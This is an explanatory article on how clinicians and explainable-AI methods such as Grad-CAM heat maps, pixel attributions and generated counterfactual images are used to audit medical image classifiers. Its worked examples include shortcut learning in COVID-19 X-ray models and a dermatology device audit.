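# How clinicians and explainable-AI methods are combined to interpret medical AI devices

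## Why a model's visual explanation needs a clinician to read it

A medical AI device is software, marketed or built for clinical use, whose output comes from a model trained on patient data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved hundreds of them, and most work on images such as mammograms, chest X-rays, and photographs of the retina. Such a device usually contains a classifier, a model that takes an image and returns a score for each possible label, such as benign or malignant. The scores come with no explanation. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to provide one. For images, this is usually a visual explanation, which is any picture meant to show what in an image influenced a classifier's output.

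A model's visual explanation has no caption, so someone has to put into words what it shows. When the image is of skin or lungs, that person needs to know medicine. Procedures that use an algorithm to make the pictures and clinicians to read them are fairly recent, and the best-documented ones date from 2023 and 2024.

### From pixels to a score

To a classifier, a photograph is a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size, comes to 150,528 of them: a red, a green and a blue brightness for every pixel. A neural network, the kind of model in almost all recent devices, passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of nodes, and a single node does very little. In a typical design it computes

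$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where the x's are the numbers coming in, the w's are weights, b is a fixed offset and a is what the node passes on. Nodes in the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to shapes and textures that combine them. The last layer produces the score, which the device compares with a decision threshold.

During training, a program sets the network's weights automatically. It runs labelled images through the network and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this many thousands of times.

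Older devices worked differently from neural networks. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a University of Washington dissertation, describes the M1000 ImageChecker, a mammography system that the FDA approved in 1998. Its programmers wrote rules for two patterns: clusters of at least three bright spots, which suggest tiny calcium deposits, and groups of lines radiating from a common point, which suggest a mass. If the system flagged a film, its developers could point to the rule. The developers of a neural network can print out every weight and still not know why it flagged an image. A weight records how strongly one node's output counts for another node, but the nodes have no names, and there may be millions of them. Researchers have worked out what some individual nodes respond to, but these findings don't explain the whole network.

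### The COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

Training can teach a model to use any feature that predicts the label, including shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease. One of the best-documented cases comes from the first year of the pandemic, when several groups announced classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt classifiers of this kind and analyzed how they worked in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following year.

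The 408 positive films in the training data came from an online collection that drew on figures in scientific papers and other web sources. The 112,120 negative films came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as in lettering, cropping or how the patient stood, therefore separated the positive films from the negative ones perfectly.

On new films from the same sources, the main model reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.992. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive film scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On films from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, the model's AUC was 0.76, according to the revised version of the study in DeGrave's dissertation. Its advantage over guessing had fallen by about half. Nine other network designs showed the same kind of drop, including some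 tailored to COVID-19.

The three researchers then made heat maps. A heat map, also called a saliency map, colours each region of an image by its estimated influence on the output. On some films the colour lay over the lungs, as it should, but on many it also lay on the image corners, the diaphragm or the laterality markers, the letters that tell left from right. To test the markers' influence, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative film. The negative film's score rose from log odds of −13.86 to −0.01, or from about a one-in-a-million chance of COVID-19 to even odds. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size moved the score as far.

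Better data collection reduces shortcuts but may not remove them all. A 2023 follow-up, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals. However, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that some likely shortcuts, such as aspects of patient positioning, also worked at the second set of hospitals. Because a model can pass a test at a new hospital partly by using shortcuts, someone also has to find out what the model is using.

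Anyone can recognize that a letter L is not a sign of pneumonia, but it takes medical training to know that radiologists don't routinely look to the diaphragm or the outline of the heart for signs of COVID-19. Both lead researchers were studying for medical degrees alongside their doctorates. As for harm to patients, DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent".

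### One skin lesion, from score to claim

In a hypothetical case, a phone app receives a photograph of a brown mole on a forearm. Its classifier returns 0.81 for "malignant", above the threshold of 0.5.

A heat map of this prediction highlights the mole and, more faintly, a patch of skin beside it. An investigator then uses a second kind of explanation, the counterfactual image, which is an altered version of the photograph that still looks realistic but changes the classifier's output. A generative model, a network that produces images, makes two of them. They score 0.15 and 0.93, on opposite sides of the threshold, so they form a counterfactual pair.

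A dermatologist, called a reader in this role, compares the two images. She writes that the mole is darker in the second image and that the surrounding skin has more brown spots. Each of these is an attribute, a visual difference that a person can describe. Her two attributes imply that, for this photograph, darker pigment and brown spots on the skin push the model's score towards malignant.

The attributes in this example come from *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), an audit of five dermatology devices. As they point out, the inference is sound only if every difference between the images pushes the score in the intended direction. If the generator also added hair that had no effect on the score, a reader comparing the images would wrongly report that hair mattered.

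The dermatologist can also judge whether it makes medical sense for the device to use a feature. Dermatologists, too, treat darker pigment as a sign of melanoma. Brown spots on the surrounding skin are harder to judge. They may reflect age or past sun exposure, and sun exposure is a risk factor for melanoma, but DeGrave, Cai and colleagues note that no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them. Whether a device should use them is debatable, and the pictures can't settle the question.

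A third kind of explanation uses concepts, which are attributes that investigators name in advance and then look for inside the model. For example, they might collect images with and without a blue-white veil, a known sign of melanoma, and find the direction in the network's activations that separates the two groups. They then measure whether the malignancy score rises as the activations move in that direction.

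### Where, what and why

A heat map shows which region of an image influenced a model's prediction, but Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) observe in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* that it typically doesn't show whether the texture, shape or size of the thing in that region mattered. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a heat map for the prediction "Northern Flicker", a woodpecker, which highlights the bird's head around a black eye and a red stripe. The model could have responded to the stripe's colour, its shape, or both. The maps also highlight the head or upper body of nearly every bird, whatever the species.

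Some classifiers for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, have turned out to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A drain often sits close to the trapped air, so a heat map that highlights both could look right to a radiologist even when the classifier is relying on the drain.

Counterfactual images go further by showing the change itself. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), a study of retinal images, the generator adds signs of disease to a healthy retina but leaves the vessels and optic disc alone, so the picture is still recognisable as the same patient's eye. But a person still has to name the difference. Achtibat and colleagues' method pairs each heat map with sample image patches that draw on the same part of the network, yet they say the labels "red spot" and "black eyes" came from their own subjective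 reading of the patches. A layperson can name a red spot, but it takes a dermatologist to name an atypical pigment network, and someone who doesn't know the term may well not notice the pattern. Concept methods also need a clinician, but at the start, to choose the concept and the images that define it.

It is harder still to establish why a classifier uses a feature. The feature helped to predict the labels in training, but the reason it helped lies outside the model. The disease may cause the feature, or sicker patients may have had their pictures taken on another machine. Skin hair, for example, influenced some dermatology classifiers. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, the dermatology audit's senior clinician, guessed that a training set might happen to contain many melanomas on hairy skin. Testing that guess requires examining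 the dataset.

In Lang and colleagues' approach, clinical specialists suggest what the signal is, and a wider panel that includes social scientists and engineers suggests why it is useful to the classifier. For example, eye make-up was associated with predictions of low haemoglobin. An eye doctor could identify the make-up, but nothing in ophthalmology explains the link. The researchers treat their answers as hypotheses for later research and make no causal claims, which seems appropriately cautious.

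### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model uses, and plausible if it looks right to a human expert, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard source for this distinction. It comes from research on natural language processing, but radiologists now use the same terms.

Suppose the mole classifier responds to a pink tint that the camera's lighting spreads over the whole frame, and the heat-map method tends to highlight whatever stands out from its surroundings. The heat map would highlight the mole and look right to the dermatologist, but it would misrepresent what the classifier responds to. *Feature salience* (2026) raises this concern about brain lesions on MRI scans, which often stand out from the tissue around them, so a method can appear right for the wrong reasons.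 The COVID-19 heat map is the opposite case, because its highlighting of the lettering looked absurd but was confirmed by the marker swap. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation more worrying than a faithful one that looks absurd, because nobody can tell it from a good explanation by looking.

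Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that explains a text classifier by highlighting random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using the system would make better decisions, because they would distrust the classifier when they saw highlighted punctuation. Yet none of the highlights would show how the classifier reached its answer. So an explanation isn't shown to be faithful by an expert approving of it or working better with it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

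Under this argument, clinicians still have a role, but a narrower one. The dermatologist with the counterfactual pair can describe how the two images differ and what the difference means medically, but she can't tell from this whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Testing that requires running the classifier on the altered image to see whether the score changes, or changing one feature by hand, as with the laterality markers. A reader's feeling that a picture makes sense should not count as evidence about the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They don't expect any method to be faithful everywhere, and would settle for knowing which models and inputs a method is faithful enough to use on.

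### One prediction and a whole device

The claim about the forearm mole concerns one photograph and may not hold for the next. Hair might raise the score in one picture and lower it in another, and an attribute that strongly affects the score in the few images that contain it will be missing from most samples of ten. Describing a device's general behaviour requires counting across many images, for example how many counterfactual pairs had more brown spots in one version, according to readers, and how often that was the more malignant-looking version.

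Several early COVID-19 papers included heat maps without a clinician to read them, but only for one to three films each, and reported no sign of shortcuts. "Problems only become clear once you look at many images," Joseph Janizek told the Allen School. In the dermatology audit, readers went through thousands of images. Even then, the result describes the device on a particular collection of images, and the readers' count depends partly on what they can notice, so a subtle change that moves the score a great deal can go unrecorded.

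Clinicians may see an explanation in two different situations. One is during patient care, when a heat map appears beside the prediction and the clinician has to decide whether to believe that prediction. The evidence for this use is discouraging. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) cites a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' decisions worse and explanations did not offset the harm. In the paper's own tests at three sites, knowing how well a heat map concentrated on the chest added almost nothing to the model's confidence as a warning of error.

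The other occasion is an audit, the main subject from here on, in which developers, regulators or outside researchers examine a device, preferably before it reaches patients. In an audit, a clinician can review hundreds of pairs, rather than decide whether to accept a single output for a patient she is treating. A colleague can review the same pairs independently, and the auditors can test a reading against the model before anyone acts on it, in case it is mistaken. If the reading passes the test, the developers can retrain the classifier or collect better images.

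## What clinicians can and cannot learn from heat maps

Heat maps are the most widely used visual explanations in radiology. They are laid over the scan, and what their colors mean depends on the calculation that produced them, which differs between methods. They look easy to read, though, and a clinician who sees a red patch over a lung will probably assume that the model used that area of the image.

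### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is one of the most common methods for making heat maps. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for everyday photographs. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where filters respond to fairly complex patterns and the feature maps still show roughly where those patterns are.

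The method first runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps, written $A^k$ for the k-th one. For every cell of every map it then computes a gradient, which is how fast the score $y^c$ for class c would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all Z cells gives each feature map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

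Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$L^c = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Software then enlarges this small grid to the size of the image and colours it.

Suppose the mole classifier had only two feature maps of four cells each, one from a filter that responds to dark pigment and one from a filter that responds to hair:

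$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose also that the gradients of the "malignant" score average 0.5 for pigment and −0.4 for hair. The top-left cell comes to 0.5 × 4 − 0.4 × 0 = 2.0, and the top-right cell to 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.7, which becomes zero. The full result is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

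so the left side of the photograph lights up, mostly at the top.

The map has lost a lot of information by this point. Hair on the right side lowered the malignancy score, but the map is blank there, as if nothing in that area mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want only the features that favour the class. The addition also merges the filters, so the top-left cell would still be 2.0 if the first filter responded to a blue-white veil instead of dark pigment.

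Real grids are coarse, too. Common networks end in 14 × 14 or 7 × 7 cells, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 16 or 32 pixels across. The smooth colour gradations on the screen come from enlarging the grid.

### Pixel gradients and removed patches

Expected Gradients works on individual pixels. It builds on an older method, Integrated Gradients, which gradually blends a baseline image, often plain black, into the real one and adds up each pixel's gradient along the way. For pixel i of image x, with baseline x′ and classifier f, the influence is

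$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The first factor causes a problem if the baseline is black. A black pixel then differs from the baseline by zero, so its influence is zero however the classifier uses it. Melanomas are usually darker than the skin around them, so a black baseline would hide the pixels of most interest.

Expected Gradients uses many real images as baselines and averages the results. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue that these baselines show unrelated anatomy, so blending them with the patient's image produces images that resemble no real scan. They instead use a generated healthy version of the patient's own image as the baseline, and report more faithful maps on three medical datasets.

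KernelSHAP alters the image and doesn't use gradients. It divides the image into patches, blanks out random sets of them, and records the classifier's score each time. From these scores it estimates each patch's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that is roughly the average change in score when the patch is added to a set of others. Blanking several patches at once helps when features are redundant. If a film carries two markers and the classifier needs only one, the score changes only when both are hidden.

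In the dermatology audit, DeGrave and colleagues used 100,000 samples for each image, which took about an hour per image on a graphics processor. Grad-CAM needs much less computation, with one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass.

### Scoring a map against an expert's outline

Researchers usually evaluate a heat map by having a radiologist outline the abnormality and comparing the two. To measure overlap, they use a threshold to turn the map into a region. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the region and outline share, divided by the total area they cover. A region of 100 pixels and an outline of 60 that share 40 pixels have an IoU of 40/120, or 0.33. Pointing accuracy, also called hit rate, is a more lenient measure of how often the hottest pixel lies inside the outline.

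In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues used both measures to test seven heat-map methods. They applied the methods to classifiers for ten findings, including fluid around the lung, lung lesions and support devices such as tubes. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. A separate group of radiologists drew their own outlines, which showed how closely one expert matches another.

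Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap (IoU) was 26.6% below the human benchmark and its hit rate 29.4% below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% below the benchmark. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or occurred in several places. But on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'. A map could also count as a hit with little overlap, as one map of a pleural effusion did with an IoU of 0.078.

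In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) added a comparison that more studies should copy. They averaged all the expert outlines in their training and validation data into a single image, used it for every patient, and scored it as if it were a heat map. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a map gives pixels inside the expert outline more heat than pixels outside it.

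| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst to best of eight heat-map methods | 0.024–0.224 | 0.160–0.519 |
| Fixed stencil | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained on expert outlines | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only one method, XRAI, beat the stencil on either dataset. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the stencil on pneumothorax and did worse on pneumonia. The stencil, which ignored the individual patient, therefore located disease about as well as the most popular explanation method, presumably because pneumonia tends to appear in similar parts of the X-ray. Arun and colleagues recommend locating abnormalities with a network trained for that task.

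Later results vary widely. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a mammography study in which three methods had pointing accuracies between 0.30 and 0.41, with Grad-CAM the best. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a pointing accuracy of 0.91 and a mean IoU of 0.72 for Grad-CAM on 912 images, but in that study the developers were evaluating their own model. The tasks also differ, and a large target in a predictable place is easier to hit than a small one that could be anywhere. Without a comparison like the stencil, it is hard to tell how good 0.91 is.

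The same review reports that 179 of 490 radiology deep-learning studies from 2016 to early 2021 used explanation methods, but only one formally measured the quality of its explanations.

### Why overlap does not measure faithfulness

An expert's outline shows where the expert sees disease but contains no information about the classifier. A heat map that closely overlaps the outline is therefore plausible, but it may not be faithful to how the classifier reached its result. The COVID-19 heat maps that highlighted lettering would have scored badly on overlap, however faithful they were.

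The results for support devices are less clear. Saporta and colleagues' classifier detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's overlap was only 0.163 and its hit rate 0.357. Grad-CAM may have failed, or the classifier could be recognizing a long tube from a short stretch of it, in which case a small hot spot would be correct. Saporta and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model or the heat-map method is at fault.

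Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps without an expert by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers and generating the maps again. This erases what the network learned, so the maps should change. For several popular methods they hardly did, which suggests that the maps mostly traced edges and textures in the image. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) reports that many methods' maps also changed little when the network was trained on randomized labels.

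Arun and colleagues ran the weight test on their X-ray classifiers, randomizing the weights layer by layer, starting from the output. A method passed if its maps ended up less similar to the originals than the maps of two randomly chosen X-rays were to each other. Grad-CAM passed on both datasets, while XRAI, which had matched the experts' outlines best, failed on both. For two other methods, maps from the randomized network matched the experts' pneumonia boxes better than maps from the trained network did.

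A heat map's agreement with experts and its dependence on the model are separate properties. If a method fails a test of whether its maps depend on the model's weights, it can't be trusted to describe the model. Passing shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way, and they could still be misleading.

Arun and colleagues also trained the same network design twice and compared the resulting heat maps. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Grad-CAM's pneumothorax maps scored below 0.5. Two networks can reach similar accuracy using different features, so the maps aren't necessarily wrong. Still, a clinician's review of one version of a device may not apply after the developers retrain it.

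### Seven radiologists and a muscle-disease classifier

*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) includes outline scores, a test on the model and clinicians' opinions in one study. Distal myopathy is a group of inherited muscle diseases. The classifier used one network to process the whole MRI scan and another to process small patches. An attention gate, which learns how much weight to give each location, joined the two networks, and the heat maps came from this combined layer. In cross-validation on 1,371 images, the classifier was right about 95% of the time.

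The study scored its maps in two ways. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all the heat that falls inside the expert's outline. If the outline contains n pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the share of the map's n hottest pixels that lie inside it. In the four-cell example above, an outline around the top-left cell would give a mass accuracy of 2.0/2.6, or 0.77, and a rank accuracy of 1.

The best heat maps averaged 0.30 for mass accuracy and 0.39 for rank accuracy. Only five MRI images had reference outlines, all drawn by one senior radiologist, and mass accuracy on them ranged from 0.06 to 0.80, so the average isn't very informative. On a public set of breast ultrasound images, all of which had outlines, the scores were lower, at 0.11 for mass and 0.15 for rank.

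Seven other radiologists, with one to nine years of experience, outlined the same five images. On average, 48% to 97% of the area each one marked fell inside the senior radiologist's outline, compared with 30% for the heat maps. When they then reviewed the maps, they complained of highlights outside the relevant muscles, called some maps "very broad and generic", and objected to the colour scale. One had expected the red areas to be more symmetrical. A few comments described individual maps as "fairly useful", but none of the radiologists agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and two said they tended to distrust it.

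The researchers also tested the maps on the classifier itself. They blurred each image step by step, once starting with the hottest regions and once with the coolest, and compared how far the classifier's output fell. If a map shows which regions the classifier relies on, blurring the hottest first should lower the output more. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the order makes no difference, the average for the muscle scans was 0.002. Scores for individual images ranged from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the maps may have been informative for some patients and backwards for others. The test may also have been too weak, since blurring can leave useful information in the image.

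The radiologists were therefore probably right to distrust the maps, although looking at them could only show that they were implausible. A good classifier can come with a poor heat map, so the radiologists could not tell from the five pictures whether they should distrust the classifier too.

### Why colour and texture defeat heat maps

DeGrave and colleagues began their dermatology audit with heat maps. They used Expected Gradients, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM, in case any one method was at fault. They learned only that the classifier may focus on the lesion, and even that finding depended on the method. Using counterfactual images for the same classifier, they found that redness, darker pigment, a blue-white veil and the presence of several pigment colours all tended to raise the malignancy score.

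The main reason is that these attributes occupy the same pixels. A lesion can be dark, multicoloured and veiled in one spot, but a heat map has only a single number for that spot. Radiology has versions of this problem, but a radiologist looking for a nodule can still learn something from the location a heat map highlights, whereas a dermatologist already knows where the mole is.

Other attributes have no particular position. The influence of a pink tint is spread over the whole photograph, so no region stands out. Skin texture is similarly diffuse. The audit's version of KernelSHAP had an additional weakness with tints because it filled each blanked patch with the image's average colour. In a pink photograph that average is pink, so removing a patch leaves the tint in place.

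Sometimes the absence of a feature influences a model's output. One of the audited apps, Scanoma, classified a harmless lesion as malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. A heat map could at most have highlighted some smooth skin, which would have given a dermatologist little reason to think of grooves. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with pneumothorax, which can appear on an X-ray as an absent lung boundary.

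The audit's evidence on this point is limited. The published comparison covers a handful of images and one classifier, and the researchers compared heat maps with a method they had improved themselves. They "surmise" that heat maps would miss most of the attributes they found. They did not have dermatologists annotate heat maps blind, as they did with the counterfactual images, so nobody knows how many attributes such a review would have recovered. Still, the problem of overlapping attributes follows from how heat maps work, so a larger comparison would not remove it.

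### Where heat maps still help

A heat map is most informative when the location of the heat is enough to raise suspicion. For example, heat on the laterality markers in the COVID-19 films was suspicious whether the classifier was using the markers' shape or their brightness. Grad-CAM is also fast enough to run on a whole test set, so a clinician can look through hundreds of maps for heat outside the anatomy.

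*PulmoX-Net*, a study of a chest X-ray classifier, included a small review of this kind. Clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 Grad-CAM maps at an average of 4.39 out of 5, and noted visible attention to image artefacts in 9 of them. For an audit, those nine maps are more useful than the average score, because the classifier had labelled all 100 images correctly and its accuracy therefore didn't reveal a problem.

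Auditors can also compare heat-map methods, but simply keeping the map that fits clinical intuition would defeat the purpose. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* gives the example of one method that highlights a lung mass while another highlights the edge of the image. The review advises radiologists to check the validation data and raise the discrepancy with the vendor.

Heat in the right place is much weaker evidence, as the chest drains showed. A classifier that relies on the film's sharpness or contrast may also produce no hot spot that reveals this. But heat over the lettering gives an auditor a specific feature to cover, move or swap before running the classifier again.

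## How counterfactual images are made for expert review

Covering or swapping a suspicious feature by hand works when a heat map has already located it, as with the lettering on the COVID-19 X-rays. Counterfactual images don't require the feature to be located first. An algorithm changes the image in a way that alters the model's output, and an expert then identifies what changed.

It is easy to flip a classifier's decision by shifting many pixels by amounts too small to see, but a dermatologist would see no difference between the original mole and the altered one. A useful counterfactual therefore has to change the image visibly, look like a real photograph, produce the output the investigator wants, and otherwise stay close to the original.

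### Turning the demands into a training loss

Most methods train a generator, a network that takes an image and returns an altered one. Training lowers a number called the loss, which includes a term for each of the three demands.

For realism, developers train a second network, the discriminator, to tell generated images from real ones. The two together form a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, a method for chest X-rays, write out the standard term:

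$$L_{GAN} = E_y[\log D(y)] + E_x[\log(1 - D(G(x)))]$$

Here D(y) is the discriminator's score for a real image y, from 0 for fake to 1 for real. G(x) is the generator's altered version of image x, and E is an average over images. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the term and the generator to lower it. If real images score 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, the term is −0.33. If the generated images improve enough to score 0.7, it falls to −1.31.

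Closeness is harder to train for, because nobody has photographs of the same mole in a benign and a malignant version. The usual solution is to convert the altered image back and compare the result with the original:

$$L_{cyc} = E_x\big[\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1\big]$$

F is a generator that works in the opposite direction, and the bars mean the sum of the pixel-by-pixel differences between the two images. (The full term also includes the round trip that starts from the other class.) The term keeps the images close indirectly, by requiring only that the original can be recovered.

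With these two terms alone, a GAN can translate X-rays with pneumonia into X-rays without it, but the classifier has no influence on the translation. Mertes and colleagues point out that such translations would at most explain a perfect classifier, and might not do so even then, because the classifier may not use redundant features. They add a third term that penalises the generator when the classifier doesn't assign the altered image to the intended class.

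### Progressive Exaggeration in the dermatology audit

DeGrave and colleagues modified Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, a method Singla and colleagues introduced in 2020. The method needs only one generator because the generator takes a target output as a second input. It divides the classifier's output range into ten bins, numbered 0 to 9. The target for bin c is its centre, c/10 + 0.05.

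The forearm mole's score of 0.81 puts it in bin 8. Given the photograph and a target of bin 1, the generator should return a version that scores about 0.15. With a target of bin 9, the version should score about 0.95. Given either altered image and a target of bin 8, the generator should return something close to the original photograph.

The generator's loss is a weighted sum:

$$L_G = \lambda_{GAN}L_{GAN} + \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_{cyc}L_{cyc}$$

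The middle term measures how far the classifier's output for the altered image is from the target. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence is zero when the distributions match.

DeGrave and colleagues set the first two weights to 1 and the reconstruction weight to 3. The original publication suggested 100 for reconstruction, but they lowered it step by step until they could see differences between the most benign and most malignant versions, while the images still resembled the original. So how much change a dermatologist can find in a pair depends partly on a setting the researchers chose by eye. They used the same weights for every device, which makes comparisons between devices fairer, but how often an attribute appears is hard to interpret on its own.

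The researchers also replaced the generator's architecture, because the original lost fine details such as hairs and added faint lines. They trained a separate generator for each combination of the five devices and two image collections, and each took a week to a month to train on a graphics processor. When they retrained a generator from scratch, the same attributes differed between the benign and malignant versions. This is reassuring, although their published examples of it come from only one app, Scanoma.

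Training doesn't guarantee that an image reaches its target, so the researchers ran the classifier on the finished pairs and kept only those whose two images were on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

### The red-dot test

The audit's most important modification was to the discriminator. The original method used a class-conditional discriminator, which compared each generated image only with real images that had received a similar output from the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that this would lead the generator to alter any feature that tends to accompany a high score, even if the classifier doesn't use it.

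To test this, they trained a new classifier to separate benign from malignant lesions, using only images without a red dot. They then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generators' training data. The dot identified melanoma perfectly in that data, but the classifier was unlikely to depend on it because none of its own training images had one. They trained one generator with the class-conditional discriminator and another with a discriminator that compared generated images with all real images.

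The first generator altered the dot along with the lesion, while the second left the dot unchanged. A dermatologist comparing the first generator's images would have correctly reported a difference in the dot, and the auditors would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on the dot.

The likely reason is that most real images in the highest bin were melanomas, and every melanoma had a dot. A class-conditional discriminator could therefore classify a high-scoring image without a dot as fake, and the generator could lower its loss by adding a dot. Across all the real images, only some had dots, so a missing dot was much weaker evidence of a fake.

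Real image collections contain many features like the dot. Ruler marks or one clinic's lighting, for example, may be more common in high-scoring images even if the classifier doesn't use them. Comparing real images with high and low scores can also make such features look like shortcuts. This is a serious flaw in an audit meant to find the shortcuts a classifier does use.

The new discriminator removes one cause of changes to irrelevant features, but it can't rule them out. Every melanoma in the test data had a dot, so even this discriminator could have learned to reject melanomas without one. It evidently didn't, but the dot was a single small artefact well away from the lesion. Two pigment patterns that nearly always occur together in the same mole might be harder to separate.

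### Why readers compare two altered images

A generator can also introduce changes unrelated to the target. Suppose a dermatologist compared an original photograph with a malignant version from the older architecture, which lost hairs. She would report that the malignant version had less hair, and an auditor might conclude that hair lowers the score, even though the generator would have removed the hair whatever the target.

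If she compared the benign version with the malignant one instead, the hair would be missing from both and would not appear as a difference. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues had their readers compare two opposing counterfactuals. This also gives more contrast, because the forearm mole already scores 0.81 and a more malignant version can score only slightly higher, whereas the scores of the two altered versions should be about 0.8 apart.

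Comparing two altered images cancels out only the faults that appear in both. The comparison would not have helped with the red dot, because the first generator altered the dot differently depending on the target.

### StylEx and its search for single attributes

A counterfactual pair can differ in several ways, and a reader may notice the most striking change and miss the others. To avoid this, Lang and colleagues designed their procedure to show one attribute at a time. The procedure uses StylEx, a method built on the image generator StyleGAN2.

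StyleGAN2 generates an image from a long list of numbers, its style coordinates. After training, a single coordinate often controls a recognisable property of the image. The standard version starts from random noise and has no connection to any classifier, so StylEx changes it in three ways. An encoder, a network that converts a patient's image into a list of numbers, replaces the random noise, so the generator can redraw that patient's image. Extra loss terms penalise differences between the original and redrawn images, both in appearance and in the classifier's response. The generator also takes the classifier's output for the original image as input. Without these changes, the generator might omit a faint sign of disease that affects the classifier's score but hardly alters the picture.

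To find attributes, the software then shifts each style coordinate of an image up and down by a fixed multiple of that coordinate's standard deviation, redraws the image and runs the classifier again. It repeats this for many images in each class and calculates the share in which the prediction changes by more than 0.15. The coordinates with the highest shares become the top attributes for that class. A filter removes coordinates that change the prediction in opposite directions.

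Suppose the search covers 200 photographs of moles. One coordinate darkens the pigment and raises the score by more than 0.15 in 120 of them. Another adds a pale area and raises the score by that much in 30. A third adds hair, raising the score in 50 and lowering it in 40. The first two stay on the list, in that order, and the third drops out.

Lang and colleagues use the filter to remove edits that make an image unlike any real one. However, it could also remove a real effect that depends on context, such as hair in this example, and an audit should report such effects. Changing one coordinate at a time can also miss redundant features, such as two markers on the same X-ray.

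StylEx measures the effect of each edit before a clinician sees it, and the clinician's task is to name a single change that recurs across several patients. In the dermatology audit, the classifier scored only whole images, so nobody knew how much each difference in a pair contributed to the change in score. But those pairs always crossed the decision threshold, whereas a StylEx edit might move a score from 0.20 to 0.36 without changing the device's decision.

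Lang and colleagues applied the method only to classifiers with an AUC above roughly 0.8, because a weaker classifier may not have learned much worth showing. This cutoff suits their aim of finding new medical signals, but an auditor may well need to examine a device that performs badly.

### When one edit changes two things

A single coordinate doesn't always correspond to a single attribute. If two attributes vary together in the training images, the generator may learn to change them together. Engineers call such attributes entangled. Reviewing more images from the same generator won't separate them.

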